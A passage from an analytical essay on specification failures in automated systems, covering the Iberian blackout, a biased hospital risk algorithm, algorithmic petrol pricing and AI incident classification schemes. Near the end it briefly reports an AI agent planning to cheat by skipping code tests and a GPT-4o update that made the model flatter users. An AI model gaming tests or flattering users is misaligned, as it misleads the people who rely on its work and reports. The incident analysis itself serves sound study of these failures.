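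The panel found that at many plants the settings of protective devices did not match the requirements or the needs of the grid. According to Power Magazine, some devices disconnected their plants at a lower voltage than the rules allowed, and others acted instantly instead of waiting for a brief peak to pass. Settings below the required level are implementation errors. Other plants in the same cascade disconnected when the rules allowed it.

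Spain's grid operator, Red Eléctrica, plans each day which power stations must run to keep the voltage within limits. In its account of the blackout, Red Eléctrica (2025) said that it made these calculations as usual, "always assuming that all groups comply with the obligations" in the regulations. This was a further domain assumption in Jackson's sense, and the panel's finding about the conventional stations suggests that it was false. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Final blackout report by European operators*, Miguel de Simón Martín, a professor of electrical engineering at the University of León, notes that the panel did not explain why the stations fell short.

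Red Eléctrica mainly blames the generators. EPRI, in a review that the electricity companies Iberdrola and Endesa paid for, points to the planning. It says that the number of voltage-controlling stations scheduled for 28 April was the lowest of 2025, and that one station declared unavailable the night before had no replacement. Both accounts can be true, and each side has emphasised the facts less embarrassing to it. The panel is the better guide because people from unaffected countries led it, although engineers from the Spanish and Portuguese operators were also members. It attributed the blackout to a combination of factors and left questions of liability to the national authorities.

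The automatic defences in both countries also worked as designed. When a grid loses generation, its frequency falls, and the usual remedy is to disconnect some customers so that demand matches supply. The defence systems did this, but disconnecting customers does not lower the voltage. EPRI warns that in a grid with poor voltage control, doing so can sometimes raise the voltage further. The designers had planned for a shortage of generation, but on 28 April high voltage caused the shortage.

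The system for classifying incidents also missed the high voltage. The legal blog gruizlegal's *Informe final sobre el apagón del 28-04-2025 en España y Portugal (ENTSO-E)* (2026) reproduces the relevant passage of the panel's report. The voltage in Spain was more than 10% above nominal for 16 seconds. European rules count a voltage violation only after 30 seconds, so the official list of violations does not include the high voltage that set off the cascade. Anyone who monitored the grid by counting violations would have missed it.

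### What the sequence proves in Spain

A lack of inertia did not start the cascade that caused the blackout. Inertia is the resistance to changes in frequency that comes from heavy rotating generators, and solar panels do not provide it. Some people argued that Spain had too little, but the voltage rose and plants disconnected before the Iberian grid fell out of step with the rest of Europe.

Low inertia may still have made the outcome worse, since the time stamps cannot rule that out. The panel's simulations indicated that more inertia would not have kept Spain and Portugal in step with the rest of Europe, because generators were disconnecting too fast, but that a larger reserve of reactive power could have prevented the cascade. Because these results describe events that did not happen, they are only as reliable as the grid model. The explanation is physically plausible, since extra inertia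 slows a change of frequency, while extra absorption of reactive power acts directly on the voltage.

José Luis Domínguez-García, who heads a power-systems group at the Catalan energy research institute IREC, told Science Media Centre Spain that the panel used a realistic simulation where data did not exist or their owners had withheld them. De Simón Martín said that some generator owners do not record when their units disconnect. In the minute before the cascade, about 208 MW of small wind and solar plants reduced output quickly or disconnected for reasons the panel could not establish. Rooftop solar panels were almost invisible to the grid operators, and the evidence that they disconnected comes from the makers of their inverters, the devices that connect panels to the grid.

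According to Power Magazine, none of the factors in the panel's account would have caused the collapse alone. If that is right, it makes little sense to ask how much of the blackout was due to the fixed power factor and how much to the protective devices. Any one of several changes might have stopped it, such as automatic switching of the shunt reactors or a lower voltage limit, and the panel recommends both. It also wants grid operators to investigate every unexpected disconnection in normal operation, to find badly set protective devices before the next cascade.

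## Measured effects of a wrong target in deployed systems

Accident reports seldom show how often a system makes bad decisions. Researchers with a large set of its decisions, harmful or not, can measure this by comparing them with what people wanted. Economists and doctors have done this for a program that US hospitals use to choose patients for extra care, and economists have tried something similar for software that sets petrol prices in Germany.

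### Ranking patients by cost

Many US health systems run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses help from dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. Places are expensive, so the health systems use commercial software to find the patients most likely to benefit. Such tools score about 200 million people a year, by industry estimates. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used.

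The software uses one year of a patient's insurance claims, including diagnoses, medicines and costs but not race, to predict the patient's total medical costs the following year. Predicted cost serves as a proxy for need. At the hospital in the study, patients above the 97th percentile of predicted cost automatically qualified for the programme. Those between the 55th and 97th percentiles were referred to their own doctors, who considered whether to enrol them.

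Obermeyer and colleagues compared the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015 with the illnesses that the hospital recorded for them. At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients 3.8, a gap of 26.3%. Laboratory tests and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients were sicker than white patients with similar scores. These measurements matter because a count of diagnoses can miss illness in people who see doctors less often.

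The software nevertheless predicted costs about equally well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. If R is the score, C the cost in the following year and H the number of chronic conditions, the averages (E) at a given score were

E[C | R, Black] ≈ E[C | R, white]

E[H | R, Black] > E[H | R, white]

Care for Black patients costs $1,801 a year less on average than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Earlier research suggests several reasons, including difficulty getting to appointments, lower trust in the health system and discrimination by doctors. A program that ranks patients by predicted cost will therefore tend to place Black patients below equally ill white patients, even if its predictions are accurate.

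To estimate how much this mattered, the researchers ran a simulation that replaced healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those who qualified automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The increase probably overstates what better software could achieve, because the simulation used illnesses the hospital recorded in the year being predicted, and a real program has only the previous year's records.

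### Retraining on a different target

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new programs in the same way, changing only the quantity each one predicted. They tested the programs on a third of the data, held out from training. For each target, the table gives the share of patients in the top 3% of scores who were Black, and the share of the test group's costs and illness that the top 3% accounted for.

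| Target | Black patients | Total costs | Avoidable costs | Active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% |

Changing the target from total costs to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients. The patients, inputs and training method stayed the same, so the difference can be attributed to the target. Accident investigators can rarely make such a comparison because companies usually repair several things at once. The comparison between Knight Capital's servers also isolated a single cause, but it was an implementation error rather than a wrong goal.

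The experiment measured who would qualify for the programme but did not measure whether they became healthier. The programme also relies on the assumption that the neediest patients benefit most, which the study did not test.

Total cost was a wrong goal under the rule that a goal is wrong if the target itself has to be replaced. One could also say that the developers falsely assumed that equally ill patients cost the same. Both descriptions lead to the same repair, and neither involves a defect in the program, which predicted costs well, as it was built to do.

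Doctors corrected very little of the error. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random among those with similar scores. Enrolling the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions at each score level would have raised the share to 26.9%. Like the pilots of the 737 MAX, the doctors were supposed to be a safeguard, but they couldn't detect the fault by seeing patients one at a time because it was visible only in data on thousands of them.

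The best corroboration came from the software's manufacturer, which the researchers contacted only after finishing their analysis. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 insured patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. A new target that combined predicted health and predicted cost reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. A company has little reason to confirm a flaw in its own product unless the flaw is real. In 2019 the improved version was still a plan, so the 84% reduction comes from a test on records.

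Later researchers have mostly reused the case. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* examines how the choice of inputs, as well as the target, affects who gets help. In 2025, *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* used the case to test a method for finding biased targets, and reported that 1,024 patient records were enough to identify the least biased of the same three targets. These analyses don't show how common the problem is in other hospitals' software.

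### Petrol prices in Germany

German petrol stations have had to report every price change to a government office since 2013, so that drivers can find the cheapest fuel. Pricing software that learns from past sales and rivals' prices became widely available in 2017. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) used the price reports to estimate how the software affected margins, the difference between retail and wholesale prices.

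The four economists did not know which stations had bought the software, so they inferred it from the stations' behaviour, as two of them explain in a summary of the work (Clark and Ershov, 2023). They looked for sudden changes in four markers: how many times a day a station changed its price, how fast it responded to competitors, and how strongly it reacted to crude oil prices and to local weather. For each marker, they found the week that best divided the station's record into before and after. If the weeks for at least two markers fell within four weeks of each other, they classed the station as an adopter. About 20% of stations qualified, and most of the changes came in the summer of 2017, as one would expect if the software was responsible.

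Assad and colleagues estimate that adoption raised a station's margin by about 15% on average. Margins rose only at stations with local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, they rose only if all of the stations adopted, and then by almost 40% compared with markets where none did. In an earlier draft (2021), Assad and colleagues estimated the increase for pairs of adopters at 38%, or 3.2 cents a litre, which is a much smaller percentage of the pump price.

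That draft also found that margins began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted pricing programs, which would fit programs that slowly learn not to undercut each other. Once both had adopted them, a station was no more likely to follow a rival's price rise, but it was more likely to match a cut immediately, which leaves a rival that expects the match with little to gain from cutting.

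### Threats to the German estimate

The weakest step is inferring which stations adopted. A new manager or a change of supplier could also alter two markers in the same month. The size of the effect depends on the definition of adoption as well. In the 2021 draft, which used three markers instead of four, about 30% of stations counted as adopters and the average increase in margins was 9%. The estimate for pairs of adopters has also changed, and *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), a survey of the field, still gives an older figure of 28%. In both versions, however, the increase depended on adoption by both competitors.

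Part of the evidence about price matching may also result from the method. Speed of response to competitors was one of the markers of adoption, so adopters would be expected to respond faster. The difference between cuts and rises is more informative, because the markers didn't require it.

Stations also chose whether to adopt the software, and an ambitious owner might buy it and raise margins for unrelated reasons. The economists therefore used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted as an instrument, a variable that affects whether a station adopts but, they assume, does not affect its margin in any other way. If headquarters subsidises the software, a station's decision depends partly on something other than its own circumstances.

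This assumption fails if a brand changed its pricing policy in other ways at the same time, which could even produce the sudden shifts that the economists read as adoption. As a check, in the 2021 draft they used local broadband quality as an alternative instrument, since most of the software needs a fast connection. The results were similar but somewhat larger, which is reassuring because a brand's pricing policy should have little to do with the broadband near a given station.

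Even if the software did raise margins, the stations may not have been colluding. Better demand prediction could also raise margins, but it should then help stations with no competitors, and those stations had no measurable gain. It is harder to rule out the explanation in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (Brown and MacKay, 2023), which presents a model where simple programs that respond to rivals' prices can raise prices even when every firm is competing. The German figures are therefore good evidence that the software softened competition, but weaker evidence that it learned to collude.

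Experiments have not settled whether pricing algorithms increase collusion. *Tacit Algorithmic Collusion*, a replication published in 2026, confirmed that simulated pricing agents can learn to keep prices high. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) let people decide whether to use a pricing algorithm that colluded when it played against itself, and found only limited evidence of more collusion. Participants often overrode the algorithm or undercut its prices. Such behaviour may be less of an obstacle to collusion at petrol stations, because software developers say that most of their customers let the programs run without intervention.

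Obermeyer and colleagues could see what the software they studied was predicting and replace that target. Nobody has done the same for the German software, whose developers reveal little about how it works. Researchers would have to run the same programs at similar stations with a different target, such as profit subject to a limit on margins, to show that its objective is the cause.

### Whose intention counts

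Jackson's formula includes a requirement, R, but does not specify who writes it. This hardly matters in the hospital case, because the software failed to meet its users' aim. Its stated purpose was to identify patients with complex health needs, and it ranked many of these patients too low.

Even a hospital that cared only about savings would have done better with a target other than total costs. The care programme was also meant to reduce costs, and Obermeyer and colleagues accept that total costs were a reasonable target. But such programmes save money mainly by preventing emergencies and hospital stays. In their results, the software trained on total costs found patients who accounted for 18.7% of those avoidable costs, while the software trained on avoidable costs found patients who accounted for 21.5%.

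Pricing software is a harder case because its purpose is to increase the seller's profit. If margins rose by 15%, the station owners got the profit they wanted at drivers' expense, much as the fund company in the flash crash got its hedge at other investors' expense. The specification succeeded under the owners' R but failed under an R written by drivers, who presumably want the prices that competition would produce.

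R can reasonably include both what the operator wants and the duties the operator owes to others. Uber did not want its car to kill pedestrians and had a duty not to, so the Tempe crash counts as a specification failure. Knight Capital had a legal duty to control its orders, so its missing controls count as well. If R included only the operator's wishes, a system that shifted all its harm onto strangers could never fail. Counting every harm to anyone would make the term useless, because an owner who raises prices by hand harms drivers in the same way as a system that raises them automatically, and nobody would look for an error in the owner's instructions.

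By this test, the German software has not failed, at least on present evidence. Competition law in most countries forbids firms to agree on prices, but not to arrive at high prices separately. Clark and Ershov report that by 2023 plaintiffs had brought more than 20 suits against RealPage, a US company whose software sets apartment rents, claiming that competing landlords had used the shared service to coordinate, which goes beyond charging high rents. The German study has no direct evidence that any petrol brand or software company coordinated in this way.

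The compromise makes the answer depend on the law, which may be inadequate. MacKay and Weinstein (2022) argue that pricing algorithms can harm consumers even when firms do not collude, so antitrust law cannot solve the problem, and they propose regulating when and how firms set prices. Clark and Ershov suggest that authorities could test pricing software in simulated markets before firms use it, and flag programs that keep prices high by punishing every price cut. If a government adopted such a rule, software that broke it would be missing a constraint, even though its code had not changed.

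## Incident collections and classification schemes

Obermeyer and colleagues could measure how often one program misjudged patients because they had a large set of its decisions. Nobody has such data for automated systems in general. The nearest substitute is an incident collection, a set of many failures that have each been assigned a cause. A collection might show what share of failures start with the specification, although, like an accident investigation, it can't show how often systems fail. Published estimates of that share range from under half to "nearly all".

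### Thirty-four control-system incidents

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety in Britain, analysed 34 incidents in which a control system failed. The analysis first appeared in 1995, and HSE's *Out of control* (2003), the second edition, repeats it unchanged. HSE gave each incident one primary cause and assigned that cause to a phase in the system's life. FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe* (2004) lists the percentages, from which the number of incidents follows:

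| Phase of the primary cause | Share | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 44% | 15 |
| Changes after commissioning | 20% | 7 |
| Design and implementation | 15% | 5 |
| Operation and maintenance | 15% | 5 |
| Installation and commissioning | 6% | 2 |

Commissioning is the testing and adjustment of a system before it enters service. Specification, design and implementation together account for 59% of the incidents, so most of these systems were unsafe before installation.

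HSE's 34 incidents are a small, non-random sample. Even if HSE had drawn them at random from all control-system failures, a 95% confidence interval for the specification share would run from about 29% to 61%. HSE wrote the booklet to make engineers and users aware of why control systems fail, and it used incidents with obvious, preventable defects. An accident caused by a forgotten hazard makes a better lesson than one caused by a worn-out relay, so the choice may have favoured specification failures.

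The booklet describes 12 of the incidents at length and summarises the other 22. Those 12 include fatal crushing, amputations, gas releases, an acid spill and a drilling rig that began to list. HSE was interested in all control systems, with or without software, which matters when comparing its figures with the others.

### Errors in spacecraft software

*Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems* (Lutz, 1993) examines software errors found during integration and system testing of two NASA spacecraft, Voyager and Galileo. Lutz took the errors that could have had significant or catastrophic effects, 87 from Voyager and 122 from Galileo, and asked "why" three times about each.

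The first answer describes the fault in the program. Lutz found four types:

- In a behavioural fault, the software has the required function but performs it wrongly. These made up 52% of the Voyager errors and 47% of the Galileo errors.
- In an operating fault, the software omits a required operation, often a check on whether incoming data are reasonable.
- In a conditional fault, a condition or limit nearly always has the wrong value. Of all the conditional faults, 73% were safety-related.
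- In an interface fault, the software interacts incorrectly with another part of the system.

The second answer concerns the human mistake behind the fault. The first three types arose mainly because developers had failed to recognise or understand a requirement. Interface faults came overwhelmingly from poor communication between teams, for instance between programmers and systems engineers. The third answer concerns how people organised the work. Lutz found that missing requirements contributed to nearly half of the safety-related errors that involved recognising requirements. She also found programmers working without documents on how the hardware behaved, which can easily lead to false domain assumptions.

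How many times an analyst asks why can therefore change how a failure is classified. Suppose a thermostat turns the boiler on at 15 degrees when the occupants wanted 19.5. The first answer is that the program contains the wrong number, which sounds like an implementation error. The second might be that the programmer thought people wanted 15, and the third that nobody had written down the right temperature. An analyst who stops at the first answer would record a coding mistake instead of a missing requirement.

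Lutz also found that errors that threatened safety began with inadequate requirements more often than other errors did. The other errors were more likely to begin in the design phase. If that holds elsewhere, specification failures should make up a larger share of a collection of serious accidents than of an ordinary list of bugs.

Lutz and Mikulski's later paper, *Operational Anomalies as a Cause of Safety-Critical Requirements Evolution*, examines anomalies that occurred after launch on seven spacecraft and led engineers to change the software's requirements. The earlier requirements had rarely been wrong. Most changes added a requirement to handle a rare event or to compensate for failed or limited hardware. In Jackson's terms, the problems look more like missing constraints and false domain assumptions than wrong goals.

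A newer count, NASA (2023), covers 55 serious software failures in aerospace and attributes 40% of them, about 22, to absent code, which includes missing requirements, missing capabilities and an inability to handle unanticipated situations. Only 18%, about 10 incidents, fell within the software discipline. The software was also much more likely to produce wrong output than to stop, and rebooting did not clear the problem. This is what one would expect if many of the programs were following bad instructions, because restarting a program does not change its instructions.

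### Counting deaths

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie (1994), in *Computer-related accidental death*, counted deaths rather than incidents or errors. He estimated that 1,100 people worldwide, plus or minus 1,000, had died in computer-related accidents by the end of 1992. He attributed over 90% of the deaths to problems in human-computer interaction, about 4% to physical causes and about 3% to software errors.

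MacKenzie had no separate category for specification failures, so the 3% of deaths attributed to software may not include all the deaths they caused. A system that gives a pilot misleading information may be working exactly as its designers specified, and he would probably have classified the resulting deaths under interaction. He also found that design flaws alone seldom caused a death, because most accidents had several causes, some of them organisational. He considered the data inadequate and called for systematic collection.

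Counting deaths gives a few disasters most of the weight. Nearly all the deaths that MacKenzie attributed to software errors happened in one event, when a Patriot battery failed to intercept a missile in the 1991 Gulf War. The two 737 MAX accidents killed nearly a third as many people as he counted across all causes. Counting incidents would give those two accidents the same weight as two workplace hand injuries.

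### Leveson's claim that nearly all accidents start with requirements

Leveson (2017), in *The Therac-25*, wrote that nearly all accidents involving software "have resulted from flawed software requirements, not implementation". A few lines later she wrote instead that almost all had involved requirements flaws rather than coding errors. She gives no count for either statement. She had spent the 30 years since the last Therac-25 overdose investigating accidents and reading reports on them, so her impression deserves some weight. But her claim does not meet the standard she praises in the same article, the US Navy submarine safety programme's rule of accepting only evidence that somebody can verify.

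The counts don't support the claim that nearly all accidents *result from* flawed requirements. HSE found specification to be the primary cause in 15 of 34 incidents. Adding every incident attributed to changes after commissioning or to design and implementation brings the total to 27 (79%), but some of those 12 were presumably implementation errors. NASA's 40% figure for absent code includes missing requirements but isn't limited to them. In Lutz's data, missing requirements were involved in nearly half of one group of errors.

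There are two reasons to think these figures understate the share of specification errors among software accidents. First, testers usually compare a program with its specification, so they remove implementation errors more easily than errors in the specification itself. Lutz counted errors that testers had caught, but later accidents come from errors they missed. Second, if only about 10 of NASA's 55 serious failures (18%) belonged to the software discipline, over 80% started elsewhere. Requirements are a likely source of many of these, though people can also enter wrong data or send wrong commands.

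Leveson is probably right if flawed requirements need only have been *involved*, but the claim is then hard to refute. Even Knight Capital's copying mistake would count, because a required check on outgoing orders would have limited the losses, and nearly every other failure would count by the same standard. HSE also listed secondary causes, but its count covers only primary causes, so it does not show how often specification was a secondary one.

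Much of the disagreement arises because the sources counted different things. HSE counted instructive failures of workplace equipment, Lutz counted dangerous errors found in testing, and MacKenzie counted deaths. The definition of failure also matters. In a presentation on spacecraft failures, NASA (2024) calls a software failure significant if software or automation did not behave as expected and serious harm followed. Its list includes the 737 MAX, whose software behaved as its designers had specified but not as the pilots expected. An analyst who defined failure as a departure from the specification would have left it out.

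The rule for choosing one cause probably makes as much difference. An analyst who must name a single primary cause has to rank factors that were all necessary for the accident. *The Therac-25* criticises investigators who place most of the blame on operators and then fix only the symptoms. Always tracing accidents back to requirements would skew the count just as much. *Fatal Software Failures in Spaceflight* reviews earlier attempts to measure the role of software and argues that people also need a qualitative understanding of the accidents. That seems right when the categories are in dispute.

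The counts support the claim that flawed or missing requirements are a leading cause of failures in safety-critical systems, and that they probably account for a larger share of accidents than of bugs.

Leveson complains that nearly all standards for safety-critical software concentrate on showing that the program meets its requirements. Software can meet its requirements and still contribute to an accident, as it did when an A320 overran the runway at Warsaw. Writing two versions of a program from the same specification doesn't solve this, since both will contain any fault in it. Lorraine Prokop, a NASA engineer, cites an experiment in which several programs written from one specification failed together substantially more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

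### Life-cycle phases, control actions and intended functions

HSE's scheme classifies incidents by the phase in which the primary cause entered the system. This suits a regulator, because each phase has people responsible for it. But the phase doesn't always identify the kind of fault. A change after commissioning may introduce a coding mistake, or it may expose a correct program to conditions its designers had assumed would never occur.

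Leveson's method, system-theoretic process analysis, starts from control rather than from the life cycle. It treats accidents as failures to keep a process within safe limits. The analyst draws the control loops, lists the commands that each controller can give, and asks how each command could lead to harm. There are four forms of unsafe control action, which the A320's ground spoilers illustrate:

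- The controller does not give a command that safety requires, so the spoilers stay shut after landing.
- The controller gives a command that is unsafe in the circumstances, such as opening the spoilers in flight.
- The controller gives a command too early, too late or in the wrong order. At Warsaw the spoilers opened nine seconds after the first wheel touched down.
- The controller stops a command too soon or continues it too long, for example by closing the spoilers while the aircraft still needs them.

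The analyst then looks for reasons why the controller might do this. The controller may have a faulty rule, lack feedback or, as at Warsaw, have an incorrect model of the process. The method can find hazards that don't involve a broken component, so it can reveal specification failures before anybody builds the system. Its drawback for classifying accidents is that a wrong rule and a wrongly wired relay can produce the same unsafe command.

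Unlike the four forms, two international standards for road vehicles separate malfunctions from other hazards. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, meaning faults in electrical or electronic equipment, including its software, and ISO 21448 covers hazards that remain when nothing has malfunctioned. These may come from an insufficient specification, which does not say what the car should do in some situation, or from insufficient performance, as when a working camera cannot recognise a pedestrian in low sun. ISO 21448 also classifies driving situations as known or unknown, and as hazardous or not hazardous. Engineers are supposed to make the known hazardous situations safe and search for the unknown ones by testing.

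In 2018, researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, proposed a different division for AI systems in general, into specification, robustness and assurance. They distinguished the ideal specification, which is what people wish for, from the design specification, which is what engineers write down, and the revealed specification, which best describes what the system actually does. They defined a specification problem as a mismatch between the ideal and revealed specifications. Robustness is the ability to stay within safe limits in unfamiliar conditions or under attack, and assurance is people's ability to monitor and control the system while it runs.

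That definition of a specification problem is much wider than one based on Jackson's framework would be. It includes a reversed wire in a thermostat, which makes the behaviour differ from what people wanted even if the written specification is perfect. In practice, DeepMind's researchers were mainly interested in badly chosen objectives, but their definition is not limited to them.

### Five cases under four schemes

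The table applies these definitions to five of the cases that official bodies investigated. ISO 21448 covers only road vehicles, so its definitions are applied by analogy to the four cases that don't involve one.

| Case | HSE phase | Unsafe control action | ISO 21448 | DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therac-25 | Design and implementation, or specification | Gives the beam with the turntable in the wrong position | Malfunction, with insufficient specification of safeguards | Specification and assurance |
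| MCAS | Specification | Pushes the nose down at a safe angle of attack | Sensor malfunction, with insufficient specification of the response | Robustness and assurance |
| Cruise | Specification, or design and implementation | Pulls over with a person under the car | Insufficient performance and insufficient specification | Robustness or specification |
| Flash-crash selling program | Specification or operation | Sells too fast for the available buyers | Insufficient specification | Specification or robustness |
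| Knight Capital | Changes after commissioning | Continues sending orders too long | Malfunction | Specification and assurance |

Under the HSE scheme, the Therac-25 accidents must be classified as either a design and implementation failure, because of the coding errors, or a specification failure, because of the missing interlock, and the evidence does not settle which. ISO 21448 works better here because it allows the two faults to be listed under separate headings. The unsafe control action is the same whichever fault one emphasises. DeepMind's division adds a category, assurance, which applies because the operators had almost no means of seeing that the machine had gone wrong.

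MCAS is hard to classify for a different reason. An engineer used to the two car standards might begin with the false sensor readings, because ISO 26262 is partly about coping with failed sensors. Under HSE's scheme, the obvious answer is specification, because Boeing had decided that one sensor was enough. But an analyst who considered only the Lion Air accident could choose maintenance, since somebody had miscalibrated the sensor. Under DeepMind's division, the false reading is a problem of robustness, and the pilots' failure to stop MCAS is a problem of assurance. These classifications differ mainly in whether a broken sensor counts as a fault in the machine or a condition the machine should be designed to handle.

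The Cruise accident is the only one that clearly falls within ISO 21448, and it involves both kinds of insufficiency. The failure to recognise the woman's legs was insufficient performance, and the gap in the rule for pulling over was insufficient specification. Under HSE's scheme, the analyst has to choose one. I lean towards the rule, because no perception system is perfect and a car that has just hit something can wait, but somebody trying to improve the cameras could reasonably choose the recognition failure.

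HSE's phases fit the flash crash badly because "specification" could mean either the general design of the selling software or the instructions for that afternoon. The fund company chose the settings when it placed the order, and it had sold more cautiously before. The general design may have been adequate, in which case the mistake was made in operation. But if the instructions count as the specification, the specification was at fault because it lacked a limit on price. Under DeepMind's division, the failure was one of robustness if a market with few buyers was an unfamiliar condition, and one of specification if it was a foreseeable condition that the instructions should have covered.

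The Knight Capital failure fits several categories, although it was chiefly a copying mistake. It would fall outside ISO 21448 because another standard covers malfunctions. HSE's scheme accurately places it under changes after commissioning, which points to the missing check on updates. It is also a specification problem under a literal reading of DeepMind's definition, because the router did something Knight did not want, and a failure of assurance, because Knight ignored the emails.

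The share of specification failures in these five cases depends on the classification scheme. It is between one and four cases under HSE's phases, and all five under DeepMind's literal definition. Leveson's forms of unsafe control action give no number, because they describe what the controller did and leave the reason for a later step. Since the share varies this much even for cases that investigators documented thoroughly, differences of 20 or 30 percentage points between collections need not mean that the underlying accidents were different.

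### Labels in the AI Incident Database

For AI systems, the evidence behind each label is thinner. The AI Incident Database is a public archive of reports about harm from AI. When McGregor (2020) presented it in *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents*, it held more than 1,000 reports. Several reports may concern the same incident. For example, the 737 MAX accidents, listed as incident 3, had 18 reports in 2020. McGregor modelled the database partly on aviation's accident databases, but an aviation record contains the findings of an official investigation, whereas the AI database relies on articles in the popular, trade and academic press.

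The database's goals, methods and failures scheme tries to get at technical causes. Pittaras and McGregor (2022), in *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, explain how an annotator works through an incident:

1. The annotator reads the reports and labels the system's goal, such as translation or face recognition. The reports nearly always make this clear.
2. The annotator looks up earlier incidents with the same goal and sees which methods people thought those systems used.
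3. From these, the new reports and general technical knowledge, the annotator infers the likely method, such as a particular type of neural network.
4. The annotator looks up incidents with that method and infers the likely technical cause of the failure.
5. Each label is marked "known" if it is nearly certain, or "potential" if it is only more likely than usual.

In one example, police arrested a man after a social network translated his "good morning" as "attack them". The software's goal was clearly translation, but the annotator could not tell from the reports what had gone wrong inside it, and so had to draw on experts' knowledge of the limitations of such software.

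The 2022 pilot covered 41 incidents, 12.4% of the database, which implies a total of about 330 at the time. Incidents received an average of 1.20 labels for goals, 2.43 for methods and 3.78 for causes. That makes about 304 labels, of which 48.68% were "known" and 51.32% "potential". The known share was probably lower for causes. If nearly all of the roughly 49 goal labels were known, only about 99 of the 255 method and cause labels were, or 39%.

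Another weakness of the procedure is that earlier labels help the annotator choose later ones, so an early wrong guess can spread to similar incidents. If annotators once decide that translation failures usually come from unrepresentative training data, the next translation failure is more likely to get that label, and the growing count will seem to confirm the first guess. This is acceptable for generating hypotheses, and Pittaras and McGregor call the work preliminary, but it would be a poor basis for estimating what proportion of AI incidents are specification failures.

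*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) reports that the database now hosts several classification schemes, none of which has been applied to all of its incidents. Some of the schemes would not help identify specification failures even if they covered every incident. One from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, classifies the harm that an incident caused. A causal scheme from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology records who or what caused the problem, whether it was intentional and when it arose. A wrong objective and a coding error in a deployed system could therefore receive the same classification.

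The database's founders expected reasonable people to classify the same incident differently, and designed it to hold competing schemes side by side. That is sensible for an archive, and Sidhu and colleagues also think several schemes can be useful because they answer different questions. But estimating the share of incidents that are specification failures requires one scheme, applied by people with access to the specifications.

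### Which failures become incidents

A classification scheme can only cover failures that somebody reported. The ILO Encyclopaedia (2011), a reference work on workplace safety, notes that computer failures mostly injure nobody and become public only if they are of general interest. McGregor says the incidents with the most reports in his database are typically more damaging, more sensational, or both.

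The bias probably leads incident collections to undercount cases where a system pursues a wrong goal without causing a conspicuous event. A reporter can describe a car dragging a pedestrian on the day it happens, but the harm from the hospital software did not happen on a particular day. If other hospitals use a similar proxy and nobody examines their data, incident collections will not include them.

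Companies also miss some of their own failures. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. They add that when harm is spread thinly, detection may depend entirely on the people affected, who need to suspect that a machine was responsible before they can report it.

Collections also leave out cases that don't fit their definition of an incident. The AI Incident Database accepts alleged harms and near misses, while the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) counts an event as an incident only if harm occurred. The Waymo cars that passed stopped school buses without hitting anyone would fit the first definition but probably not the second. The EU's AI Act has a still narrower definition of a serious incident, which includes deaths, serious harm to health, property or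 the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental-rights obligations. Companies must report such incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm. Those reports may contain better evidence than newspapers do, but they will leave out near misses, which have been very useful in aviation.

People also disagree on how to count repeated failures. If one version of a program makes the same mistake in 20 cars, that could be counted as one incident or 20. Counting 20 would make a single false assumption look like a common type of failure, but counting one would hide how many people it endangered.

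### Incidents involving AI agents

AI agents, which carry out tasks using tools such as web browsers and computer accounts, make the causes of incidents harder to reconstruct. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) propose three groups of factors. System factors come from development and stay the same across uses, such as the training data, the reward or the developer's standing instructions. Contextual factors are specific to one occasion, such as an ambiguous request, a faulty tool or a web page with hidden malicious instructions. Cognitive errors are failures in the agent's own observation, understanding, decisions or actions.

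The three groups form a chain in which system and contextual factors lead to a cognitive error, which leads to harm. This resembles Lutz's repeated "why" and doesn't require analysts to choose a single primary cause. However, specification failures can fall into different groups. Ezell and colleagues acknowledge that a misspecified reward can be a system factor, because it is part of the agent, or a contextual one, because it expresses the goal of the task. They advise analysts to choose whichever label suggests a useful repair. An ambiguous user request would normally be contextual, and the agent's misunderstanding of it would be a cognitive error.

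The choice is reasonable for someone who wants to prevent the next incident, because redesigning the reward and explaining the task more clearly are different repairs, and both might help. But the labels can't be used to count specification failures, since the same mistake in the instructions could appear under any of the three headings.

To test these explanations, investigators need information that public databases usually lack. Ezell and colleagues ask for logs of the agent's actions, documents describing the system, access to it, and details of its tools. They also ask for the agent's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a task before acting. In one evaluation, an OpenAI agent's chain of thought showed that it planned to cheat by skipping the tests meant to check its code. An investigator who saw only the finished code might have mistaken the result for an ordinary programming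 error.

Developers often have good reasons to keep such records private, because they may contain users' messages or commercial secrets. Even full access doesn't guarantee an explanation. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model flatter users and agree with them too readily. Although the company had all the training records, it could say only that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may have combined to cause the problem.

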